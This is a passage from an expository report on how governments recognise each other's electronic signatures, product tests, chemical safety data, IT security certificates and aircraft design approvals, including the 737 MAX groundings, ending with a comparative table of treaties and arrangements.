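The 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures is meant to reduce that uncertainty. It presumes that a signature is reliable if the data used to create it belong to the signer alone and are under the signer's sole control, and if any later change to the signature can be detected. If the signature is also meant to guarantee the text, changes to the text must be detectable too. These criteria fit digital signatures well. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A certification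 company issues a certificate that links the public key to a named person. Other techniques can qualify, but a typed name would hardly meet the criteria.

Under the 2001 law, a foreign certificate has the same effect as a domestic one if it offers "a substantially equivalent level of reliability", regardless of where the company has its offices.

### The 2022 model law

UNCITRAL's 2022 model law on identity management and trust services extends this approach to a whole industry. Identity management means checking who someone is and giving them credentials, such as a login, to prove it online. Trust services confirm something about a file or website, and include electronic signatures, electronic seals for organisations, time stamps, archiving, registered delivery and website authentication.

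Suppose India had enacted this law, and the Polish factory used a Warsaw company's signature service to sign a change to the pump contract but later denied that the change was binding. Under the reliability test, the Indian court would have to decide whether the method was "as reliable as appropriate" for its purpose. It could consider the company's operating rules, security, staff and finances, as well as independent audits, recognised international standards and any declaration by a supervisor. It might require a more reliable service for a €5 million order than for a €5,000 one.

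A signature also passes the test if other evidence proves that the method did identify the factory and show its approval, even if the technology was weak. Without this rule, a firm that had undoubtedly signed could escape a bad bargain by finding a flaw in the software.

A court makes this judgment only after a dispute has begun. The law therefore also lets an authority chosen by the state designate services as reliable in advance and publish a list of them. If India had designated the Warsaw company's service, the court would presume it was reliable unless the factory proved otherwise. Designation gives businesses certainty, but the state needs an office with enough technical skill to assess providers and keep the list current. A service not on the list can still pass the ordinary test.

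For foreign services, the model law requires an equivalent level of reliability and requires courts and authorities to consider recognised international standards. Location does not matter, and a foreign provider can seek designation itself. Levels are difficult to compare because the model law doesn't create a common scale. The European Union, for example, grades electronic identification as low, substantial or high, while American federal guidelines use numbered levels with different requirements. Each country therefore has to work out for itself which foreign level matches its own.

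### Enactments

UNCITRAL's status table of 1 September 2026 shows how far states have followed each text.

| Model law | What it adds to national law | Rule for foreign services | States with enactments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce (1996) | Electronic files can meet paper requirements | None | 87 |
| Electronic signatures (2001) | Criteria for reliable signatures, duties of signers and certifiers | Substantially equivalent reliability | 40 |
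| Identity management and trust services (2022) | Duties of providers, reliability tests for several services, advance designation | Equivalent reliability | 0 |

As with the arbitration law, UNCITRAL counts legislation that a model law only influenced. Some federal states legislate by province or state, so the 87 states counted for the 1996 model law contained 170 enacting jurisdictions at the end of 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025).

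Age explains part of the gap. Legislatures are slow, and the 2022 law is only four years old, so its lack of enactments doesn't prove it has failed. By comparison, UNCITRAL's 2017 model law on electronic transferable records, which lets a file replace a paper bill of lading or promissory note, had ten enacting states after seven years and now has thirteen, including China, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. But age can't explain why the 2001 law, only five years younger than the 1996 one, has fewer than half as many enactments. Neither of those two totals has grown since the end of 2024. Timor-Leste enacted the 1996, 2001 and 2017 laws in 2024 but not the 2022 one.

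The 1996 law is also easier to adopt. It removes obstacles from existing statutes, needs no new office, and helps domestic traders at once, even if no other country enacts it. The signature law is less necessary for a state that already has the 1996 law's general signature rule, and 37 of the 40 states that enacted it have both laws. A government that wants the certainty of designation under the 2022 law must decide who will judge providers. Much of that law's benefit comes from cross-border recognition, which grows as other countries adopt the law.

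Many governments also had rules of their own. No EU member has enacted the 2001 law, and only France, Ireland, Malta and Slovenia are listed under the 1996 one. EU law has covered electronic signatures since 1999, and a 2014 regulation made the system uniform. National supervisors check providers, publish lists of those that qualify, and accept each other's lists. As adopted in 2014, the regulation gave a non-EU provider the same status only if the EU had an agreement with the provider's country. UNCITRAL's approach lets a court look at the foreign service itself, whereas the EU made recognition depend on who supervised it. A court can assess one signature after the event, but a service that millions of people rely on every day needs continuing checks on its provider.

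## Shared product tests and chemical safety data

A country that accepts foreign products without retesting them has to trust foreign laboratories, much as EU members trust the supervisors of each other's signature providers. Governments are more cautious about laboratories because a testing mistake can lead to injuries. EU members found a way to accept each other's tests. The EU and the United States tried to do the same in 1998, mostly without success. A less ambitious arrangement for chemicals has worked since the 1980s.

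### Cassis de Dijon

The German retailer Rewe wanted to import crème de cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required at least 25 per cent in a fruit liqueur, so the authorities told Rewe it could not sell the drink. In 1979 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban broke the treaty rule on free movement of goods. If a firm lawfully made and sold a drink in one member state, other states normally had to let it in.

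The judgment also contained a large exception, which the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis emphasises in a chapter of *EU Law Stories*, edited by Nicola and Davies (2017). States could keep barriers needed for public health, fair trading, consumer protection or tax supervision. Germany lost because its minimum alcohol requirement served no such purpose, and a label could tell buyers how strong the drink was. The Court was more cautious where the risk was real. It let the Netherlands ban the preservative nisin in cheese, and in 1986 it let France keep out German woodworking machines whose design assumed better-trained operators.

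Recognition therefore depends on whether two countries protect people equally well, even if their technical rules differ. Equal protection is hard to judge product by product, and at first a firm whose product was refused had to go to court. A 2008 regulation required the national authority to prove the risk, hear the firm and decide within 20 days. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation*, estimate that a little over 20 per cent of goods trade within the EU relies on mutual recognition alone. Most of the rest falls under common EU rules.

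### Common requirements and technical standards

Until the 1980s every EU government had to agree to a common rule, and the rule settled each technical detail. One directive, on whether hill-farming tractors would roll over, contained almost 20 drawings and a four-page calculation. Under the "New Approach", which the EU introduced in 1985, the law states only the essential safety requirements, and governments can adopt it by qualified majority. European standards bodies then write the technical specifications.

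If a kettle maker follows the insulation standard, its kettle has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must treat it as lawful unless they can show otherwise. A maker with a new design can ignore the standard but must then prove that the kettle meets the legal requirement. The EU AI Act uses the same approach.

Makers of low-risk products declare for themselves that their products meet EU requirements and attach the CE mark. For riskier products they need a certificate from a notified body, a laboratory or certifier that a member state has designated. The certificate is valid throughout the EU, and makers may choose a notified body in any member state, so one careless body can let unsafe products into every country. Some governments designated incompetent bodies as a favour to domestic firms. Since a 2008 reform, each member state has had a single national accreditation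 body, which its counterparts review. The number of notified bodies then fell considerably.

Accreditation does not stop a manufacturer from deceiving its certifier. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French inspectors found out in 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the firm's quality system for years.

### Managed mutual recognition

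Nicolaidis calls an unconditional right to sell under home-country rules "pure" recognition. EU governments found it too risky and wrote conditions into their laws, producing what Nicolaidis calls managed mutual recognition. Besides prior checks, monitoring and the right to withdraw, governments can make access less automatic, for example by requiring a foreign lawyer to pass an extra exam. They can also limit recognition to certain types of customer, such as by recognising foreign insurers for businesses but not for households.

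A government that is lenient on one condition can be stricter on another. For instance, it might accept a partner whose rules differ from its own if the arrangement starts with a few products and inspectors visit often. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, add that monitoring turns trust in particular officials into confidence in the whole system, because each side keeps learning how the other works. Monitoring also takes staff and money. They call withdrawal a "nuclear option" that can be hard to use once firms and technology have connected the two markets.

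Because nearly every real arrangement is managed in this sense, the concept doesn't predict which ones will succeed. Nicolaidis and Shaffer attribute success to the similarity of the two regulatory systems, each government's ability to make its own agencies comply, and shared institutions that can settle disputes. The EU has a common court and the European Commission to enforce its rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only one other case in which states recognise each other's product rules in general, which is the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Goods that are legal in one country can be sold in the other, with exceptions such as high-risk foods and gaming machines.

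### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The agreement the EU and the United States signed in May 1998 was more modest because each side kept its own safety rules. A French laboratory would test a telephone against American requirements, and the American authorities would accept the result. The agreement had a separate annex for each of six sectors, with a transition period of 18 months to three years during which regulators were to build confidence in each other.

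| Annex | American regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | FCC | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | Operated from 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Never operated |
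| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Never operated, defunct by 2003 |
| Drug-factory inspections | FDA | Stalled until a revision in 2017 |

The first two annexes worked because telecommunications was becoming a global industry with international standards, and the FCC had begun to let private laboratories certify equipment. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies for telecommunications and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. But the EU was also beginning to let manufacturers declare conformity themselves, so American exporters soon had less need of the designated bodies.

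The boat annex lapsed when the EU added noise and emission limits that the annex did not cover. American boatbuilders had hardly used it because they preferred the European certifiers who already knew their products.

The electrical safety annex failed because Europe stood to gain more from it than the United States did. American makers could already sell in the EU by declaring that their own products met its rules, whereas European makers needed a laboratory approved by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. No American industry lobbied for the annex. OSHA complained that the EU had forwarded laboratories' applications without serious review and that many were not in English. It insisted on visiting the laboratories itself. The Commission replied that the annex required OSHA to rely on European authorities for such visits. The text supports the Commission, but OSHA would have had to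 answer for any worker electrocuted by a badly tested machine.

The medical device annex drew a further objection because private notified bodies in Europe did work that the FDA did itself. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer groups, called it unacceptable to shift public duties to private firms in another country. The annex was narrower than this criticism suggests, covering inspections of makers' quality systems for all devices but product evaluations only for selected devices of low to medium risk.

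According to FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), neither side was ready to list any assessment bodies when the three-year transition ended in December 2001, so they extended it by two years. In the following twelve months, the FDA carried out six joint audits with European assessors, very few for a system meant to replace the FDA's own inspections. The extension ended without a result.

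The surviving annexes covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had in mind. In 2004 the Commission concluded that such agreements were not worth pursuing where the partners' rules differed. It preferred "enhanced" agreements, in which the partners align their rules first. That year the EU and the United States signed one on 49 types of marine equipment, which was easy because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. The European Commission's *Agreements on Conformity Assessment and Acceptance of Industrial Products (ACAAs)* (2004) describes a similar model for neighbouring countries that adopt EU product law.

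### How drug regulators assessed each other

Regulators inspect drug factories to check, for example, that workers keep equipment sterile and that records match what the factory produced. The 1998 annex would have let the FDA use European inspection reports once it had found the two systems equivalent. The FDA decided it had to study the EU directives and each member state's laws, agencies and practices. It also wanted joint training and inspections, but said it had too little money for the extra work. In 2002 the two sides agreed to leave their disagreement unresolved.

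The work was feasible, since Canada assessed the same 15 European systems in less time than the FDA had. The difference was probably that the FDA wanted the result less. Trade officials had promoted the American agreement, and an FDA official said that the agency would not compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance.

By the 2010s the FDA had stronger reasons to rely on foreign inspections. Many factories supplying the American market were in India and China, and inspectors sent to Europe could not visit them. In 2012 Congress authorised the FDA to rely on foreign inspectorates that it found capable of meeting American requirements. From 2014 the FDA observed audits in which inspectors from some European countries examined the inspectorate of another. It also reviewed each country's legislation, conflict-of-interest rules, procedures, training and inspection reports. The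 EU assessed the FDA in return.

The revised annex took effect in November 2017, when the FDA had approved eight of the 28 national inspectorates. The FDA approved the last in July 2019, five years after the first observed audit. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), an FDA official's account, explains that the regulators rely on each other's factual findings. The FDA still decides what those findings mean for a drug, and it may still inspect a European factory itself. The annex at first left out vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma and veterinary drugs.

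### Chemical safety data

A new pesticide needs many laboratory and animal studies. If every country demanded its own studies, the maker would pay for the same work several times and more animals would die. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich countries, bound themselves to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory had followed two sets of common rules. The system is called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

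The Test Guidelines describe how to run each experiment. In the standard test for short-term poisoning of fish, the laboratory keeps groups of fish for 96 hours in water containing different concentrations of the chemical, counts the deaths, and estimates the concentration that kills half the fish. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice govern how the laboratory works. Each study needs a responsible director, a written plan, checks by staff who are not running it, and an archive of the raw data. The United States had introduced similar rules in the late 1970s after inspectors found invented results at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing firms.

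Governments check whether laboratories follow these rules. The OECD text *Mutual Acceptance of Data* describes a 1989 act that set out how governments recognise each other's checks. Each government has an authority that inspects the country's laboratories and audits selected studies, and teams of foreign inspectors periodically evaluate that authority. A country that doubts a particular study can ask the authority in the laboratory's country to audit it.

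The obligation covers test data but not the conclusions governments draw from it. Suppose a Japanese laboratory finds that a pesticide kills half the fish at two milligrams per litre. Germany and Canada may not demand a second test, but Germany can ban the pesticide near rivers while Canada allows it there. Governments gave up little control under this narrow form of recognition. The benefits were also more evenly spread than under the electrical safety annex, because chemical firms in many countries needed approval abroad.

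According to the OECD, all 38 members and seven other countries now take part in the data system. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The OECD's website credits the whole amount to the data system, whereas the report calls the system a major basis for the savings. The estimate comes from the organisation that runs the system, and it depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated, which nobody can observe. Even so, the system does save money, because without the rule some countries would certainly demand duplicate studies.

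When countries share a test method, they also share its weaknesses. If the standard fish test misses a harmful effect, they all receive the same falsely reassuring data. In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, academic toxicologists complained that regulators gave too much weight to studies that followed good laboratory practice and too little to newer methods that might detect subtler harm. Compliance with good laboratory practice shows that a laboratory did a study properly and kept honest records, but the study's method may still have been unsuited to detecting the harm.

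### Accreditation networks

Laboratories outside the chemicals system can gain acceptance abroad through accreditation. Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate each other, and those that pass join an arrangement whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A manufacturer in Poland can therefore rely on an accredited laboratory in India without inspecting it.

Until 2026, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran these arrangements for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran them for bodies that certify products, people and management systems. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both and launched its own arrangement. *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), by Australia's accreditation body NATA, says that the new organisation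 has taken over all their functions. For manufacturers, the merger mainly simplifies administration, since the method of peer evaluation is the same.

The members earn fees from the laboratories they accredit, so they have some reason to be lenient with them and with each other, but a member with a reputation for laxity would make every member's accreditations less valuable. The arrangements do not bind governments. A regulator can accept an accredited foreign laboratory's report, which the Commission suggested in 2004 as an alternative to agreements like the one with the United States, or it can insist on a laboratory of its own choosing. For products that need a notified body, the EU accepts certificates only from bodies in its member states or in countries with which it has an agreement. An accredited laboratory elsewhere can supply test results, but a notified body has to decide whether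 to use them.

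## Software security certificates and aircraft approvals

Accreditation may lead a government to trust a foreign laboratory, but does not require it to. In IT security, 36 governments go further by accepting each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Aviation authorities approve whole aircraft based largely on a foreign authority's work. A firewall's software and an airliner's flight controls are too complex for every country to examine from scratch, so the receiving authority has to rely on another authority's judgement as well as its data.

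### Profiles, targets and assurance levels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for describing and checking the security of IT products. They provide a catalogue of requirements and a method for checking whether a product meets the ones its maker or buyer has picked. They don't set one level of security that every firewall must reach.

A protection profile lists the requirements for one type of product. A profile for firewalls might require administrators to log in over an encrypted connection and the device to record the traffic it rejects. A security target is the maker's document about a single product. It names the version, states which parts the evaluators will examine, and lists the requirements those parts should meet. The maker can copy these requirements from a profile or write its own.

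The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how thoroughly evaluators check the maker's claims. As the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme points out, a higher level does not always mean better security. A firewall can hold an EAL4 certificate even if its maker claims much less about its security than the maker of an EAL2 firewall does.

The maker chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the work from experience as an evaluator in an American laboratory. The evaluator unpacks the device and follows the maker's instructions to reach the exact configuration that the certificate will cover. If the security target lists twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. The evaluator also feeds the device forged credentials and checks that it rejects them for the right reason.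 Finally, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws and tries to exploit them. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

### Members that issue and members that accept

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) dates from 1999. Half of its 36 members, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Poland, issue certificates and accept those of other members, according to Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA*. The other half, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Indonesia, only accept certificates. Their governments can choose from a long list of evaluated products without paying for a certification body.

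Issuing certificates takes staff, and some members have decided it isn't worth the effort. Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* records that Singapore left in 2015 because it lacked the resources for the programme, rejoined in 2016 as a member that only accepts certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. Britain stopped issuing in 2019. Its cyber security agency said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few makers asked for certificates. New Zealand stopped in 2021. The five newest members (Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus) all joined only to accept certificates.

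A state that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members watch its certification body handle a real case. The members then vote on whether to admit the state as an issuer, and they repeat the check about every five years. The CCRA is a clear example of managed mutual recognition because members check issuers before admitting them and monitor them afterward.

Members also kept a national-security exception, which lets them decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with their own law, particularly if the product is meant to protect classified information. Recognition also does not oblige a government to buy anything. For its national security systems, the United States requires products to match protection profiles published by its own National Information Assurance Partnership, though foreign laboratories can do the evaluation. *One Year of EUCC*,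 a post by the testing company atsec, reports that 52 products on the American list come from the more than 238 evaluations the company completed under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. The post does not give the number that sought an American listing, so the figure shows that the route works but not how easy it is.

### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. This was commercially attractive because a maker that could use one certificate nearly worldwide could spread the cost of the evaluation over a much larger market (atsec, 2012).

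Two certificates at the same level could mean different things. One firewall's EAL4 certificate might cover a long list of functions, and another's only a short list written by its maker. The higher levels also depend more on the evaluator, who has to judge design documents and decide which attacks to try. In Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), the members' management committee called for common profiles that would make results repeatable and comparable. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) concluded that some governments apparently no longer trusted others' certificates at the levels they had accepted before. Laboratories earn more from deeper evaluations, so atsec had reason to resent the change, but its explanation fits what the governments did.

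The revised arrangement took effect in September 2014, with a three-year transition. Members now recognise a certificate in full if the product conforms to a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments, makers and laboratories write together and which can include checks up to EAL4. They recognise other certificates only up to EAL2. Under the rule on Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page, if a Canadian body certifies a firewall at EAL4 without a collaborative profile, Japan need only treat it as EAL2. Two members objected to the EAL2 limit in 2012, though all 26 eventually signed.

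Governments therefore made deeper recognition depend on a common test, which had to be developed for each type of product. The first of these tests, called collaborative profiles, appeared in February 2015 and covered drive encryption, network devices and firewalls. A product without one had lost recognition it previously had.

A group of European states kept a more generous arrangement among themselves. According to CyberCercle (2026), they typically recognised certificates up to EAL4, and higher ones for smart cards and devices with tamper-resistant casings. They had already agreed on detailed methods of attack for those two categories, so the higher certificates also rested on common tests.

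### What the certificates are worth

An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, list the time and cost, and the disadvantage to makers that can't afford it, among the oldest complaints about the system. Patel attributes much of the delay to paperwork. Makers assemble the required design descriptions from sales datasheets or copy a security target from an earlier product, and the documents then go back and forth until they match the device.

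Documents matter so much because evaluators compare a product with its description. If the maker leaves a popular feature out of the description, nobody examines that feature. Evaluators also often assume a weak attacker, with little time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Patel recalls a certified device for entering bank PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

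To test the system's results, Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 current and archived certificates with the American government's database of software vulnerabilities. They found 362 products with at least one known flaw. About 59 per cent of the flaws became public after certification, so evaluators could not have found them by searching public sources. The other 41 per cent were already public. Some of these may lie outside the part of the product that the laboratory examined, and the automated matching was wrong in about one case in ten, but the share is too large for these caveats to be reassuring.

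They then found that assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of flaws (−0.02) and a moderate negative one with their average severity (−0.28). So products that were evaluated more strictly tended to have less serious flaws, though hardly fewer. The evaluation may not be the cause, since a maker willing to pay for a high level may also write better software. The comparison leaves out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database.

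In the most embarrassing case, researchers found in 2017 that certain Infineon smart-card chips with high-level certificates generated weak encryption keys, so that an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. Estonia's national identity cards used such a chip. An Austrian provider had sent EU governments a warning in June, but it named other products, and the Estonian government learned that its cards were affected only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. Countries recognized each other's certificates but had no comparable system for sharing news of flaws in certified products. Janovsky and colleagues built software to trace which certificates depend on which. Somewhat reassuringly, *Chain of trust* (2024), a related study, found only 14 products that were certified while relying on a component whose certificate had already been archived.

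A certificate covers one version in one configuration. When the maker releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers know about. Certifying AI models that developers keep updating will raise the same problem. A maker can have small changes approved without a new evaluation, but this is slow. In one case Janovsky and colleagues describe, an update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Members try to limit the problem by archiving certificates after five years. The United States lists products for only two, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022).

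Defenders of the system reply that critics expect too much from a certificate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security still recommends certified products because an independent laboratory has verified the maker's claims by a common method, which reduces the risk of compromise, but it disclaims any endorsement or warranty. Patel agrees that a laboratory with an honest list of a product's components will reliably catch old flaws inherited from them. This is a fair defence of the evaluators, but it is less helpful to an official who sees only the word "certified", because few buyers open the documents that describe the limits.

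### The EU's own scheme

The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) keeps the Common Criteria as the evaluation method and grades certificates as "substantial" or "high", depending on how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed. Certification bodies have issued EUCC certificates since February 2025, and since March 2026 they can no longer issue new certificates under the old national schemes.

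The regulation requires certificate holders to analyse suspected flaws that appear after certification, report serious ones and propose remedies. If there is no remedy, the certification body withdraws the certificate. Bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level must also admit a team of foreign assessors at least every five years.

Common rules have not yet produced uniform practice. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, reported after two years that its members still needed to harmonise how they assess laboratories for the scheme, and held a workshop on the issue in April 2026.

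A certificate from outside the EU gains EUCC status only if the issuing country has an agreement with the EU. Among other things, the country needs an independent public authority with powers to investigate and punish, and a procedure for handling vulnerabilities. EU members can keep their existing arrangements with other countries for a limited period. The sec-certs *Common Criteria* database lists French EUCC certificates next to American ones, but the EU's conditions for accepting foreign certificates are now stricter than the CCRA's.

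### How one authority validates another's aircraft

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design. Boeing gets its certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Airbus from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Before a European airline can register a new Boeing model, EASA has to approve the design too. The FAA's review can take five years, and neither regulators nor manufacturers want to repeat all of it.

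The United States and the EU therefore signed a bilateral safety agreement in 2008, which entered into force in 2011. The home authority checks the design in full, and the foreign authority "validates" the result. The foreign authority asks for evidence where its own rules differ, and itself examines novel features and a list of subjects it considers especially important for safety. It accepts the home authority's findings on everything else. Many parts and minor design changes need no validation. Either side can suspend its acceptance of the other's findings if it loses confidence in them.

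Aviation also has a procedure for problems found after approval. The home authority keeps monitoring the design, and when it finds a hazard, it orders a repair or restriction through an airworthiness directive, which other authorities normally adopt. An aircraft therefore stays approved after such a repair, unlike a firewall, which may lose its certification when it is patched.

One obvious weakness of validation is that the foreign authority can focus on what is new and dangerous only if the maker and the home authority have recognised it and described it accurately.

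### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to that design, and EASA validated it later the same month. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS took its reading from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

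American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing had a unit of several hundred employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the plans for showing that the MAX met the rules, and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

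That year Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within a few seconds. A congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the employees acting for the FAA reported undue pressure.

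EASA had not reviewed the MCAS safety analysis. Boeing had presented the software as an extension of an existing trim system, and the congressional report quotes a 2013 internal note warning that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. A validating authority leaves the review of familiar-looking features to its partner. EASA relied on the FAA, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees, so every approval depended on the same analysis.

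In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

### Groundings and return to service

After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, the FAA told airlines that the aircraft was still airworthy. Other authorities would normally have followed the country that certified the design, but this time they acted without waiting for the FAA.

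| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Allowed it back |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA acted a few hours after Canada, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. The two-day gap matters because the authority that knew the design best was the last of the five to act. Each of the others could close its airspace without anyone's consent, and that power protected the public better than the validation had. China's much longer ban is harder to interpret because it lasted through a trade dispute with the United States.

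EASA set four conditions for lifting its ban. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any of that work to the FAA. It would carry out its own review of the design. It had to be satisfied that investigators understood both accidents and that pilots had been adequately trained. The review went beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight controls and to how crews cope with several alarms at once. In September 2020, EASA's pilots tested the modified aircraft in a simulator near London and in flights from Vancouver, more than two months after the FAA's test flights.

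Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to switch off if they disagree, and to act only once each time the nose rises too far. Pilots could always overpower the redesigned system, and they needed simulator training before flying the MAX again. The FAA and EASA both required these changes, but EASA went further on some points. It let crews silence a false stall warning by cutting its power, and banned autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop a third, calculated source of the angle-of-attack reading.

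In its review, EASA found things to change that the FAA had been prepared to accept. The review required money, engineers and the cooperation of Boeing and the FAA. EASA got that cooperation because Boeing could not sell the aircraft in Europe without EASA's approval.

### What changed in reliance

In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA must also individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions behind them.

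In early 2021 EASA announced that it would involve itself more closely in American projects and review safety-critical parts independently. The same month Boeing delayed its 777X airliner, partly because of what it called an updated assessment of global certification requirements. Foreign regulators also influenced American requirements. In December 2022 Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX with the calculated sensor reading and a means of silencing false warnings, addressing two of the European and Canadian regulators' main concerns.

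Neither side ended the 2008 agreement, and they continued to rely on each other in routine matters. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded that version at once and EASA adopted the order, even though no European airline was flying an affected aircraft. The FAA has also begun to trust Boeing again. In 2019 it took back the final sign-off on each new MAX from Boeing's staff, and in September 2025 it let them resume signing off some aircraft, in alternate weeks.

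Reliance came under a different kind of pressure in January 2026, when President Trump threatened to withdraw American approval from Canadian-built aircraft because Canada had not yet approved several Gulfstream business jets. The 737 MAX crashes had led validating authorities to take longer to review foreign designs, and a government whose manufacturers are waiting can call that delay a trade barrier.

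## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Europe's aviation authority could ground the 737 MAX because its agreement with the United States left it that power. Nearly every arrangement that many governments have joined leaves them some way out, but so do several that hardly any governments have joined.

| Arrangement | What it makes common | Members in 2026 | Years from adoption to entry into force | Way out | Who gained, who lost |
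|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Convention (1958) | Enforcement of foreign arbitral awards | 172 | 1 | Seven grounds for refusal | Award winners gained; debtors with assets abroad lost |
| Apostille Convention (1961) | Proof that a signature is genuine | 130 | 3 | Objection to a newcomer within six months | People with papers to use abroad gained; consulates lost a chance to spot bad ones |
| Sales convention, CISG (1980) | Law of sale between businesses | 97 | 8 | Traders can exclude it; states can drop parts | Firms without foreign lawyers gained; small buyers who complained late lost |
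| Aircraft Protocol (2001) | Lenders' rights over aircraft | 87 states and the EU | 4 | States choose the insolvency rule | Lenders, manufacturers and borrowing airlines gained; airlines' other creditors lost |
| E-commerce model law (1996) | When a file can replace paper | 87 | – | States may change the text | Domestic traders gained; no obvious loser |
| Chemical safety data (1981) | Test methods, laboratory practice, acceptance of data | 45 | – | Each state judges the risk itself | Chemical makers gained; laboratories lost repeat work |
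| Hamburg Rules (1978) | Sea carriers' liability | 36 | 15 | No reservations | Cargo owners gained; carriers lost |
| Security certificates, CCRA (1999) | Evaluation method, acceptance of certificates | 36 | – | National-security exception; low cap without a shared profile | Makers selling abroad gained; those without a shared profile lost ground in 2014 |
| Judgments Convention (2019) | Enforcement of foreign court judgments | 33 | 4 | Excluded subjects, grounds for refusal, right to decline a member | Winners of lawsuits gain; defendants with assets abroad lose |
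| Rotterdam Rules (2008) | Sea carriers' liability | 5 | Not in force | Parties to volume contracts can depart from many rules | Cargo owners would get higher limits; small shippers feared volume contracts |
| EU–US testing agreement (1998) | Acceptance of product tests | 2 | 2½, for two sectors of six | Regulators could decline to approve laboratories | European makers stood to gain most; American regulators feared the blame for accidents |
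| EU–US aviation agreement (2008) | Acceptance of design findings | 2 | 3 | Own review, suspension, grounding | Manufacturers gained; passengers bore the risk of error |
| Space Protocol (2012) | Lenders' rights over satellites | 1 | Not in force | States may delay creditors | Start-ups might have gained; large operators expected extra cost |

A dash marks arrangements that need no ratification.

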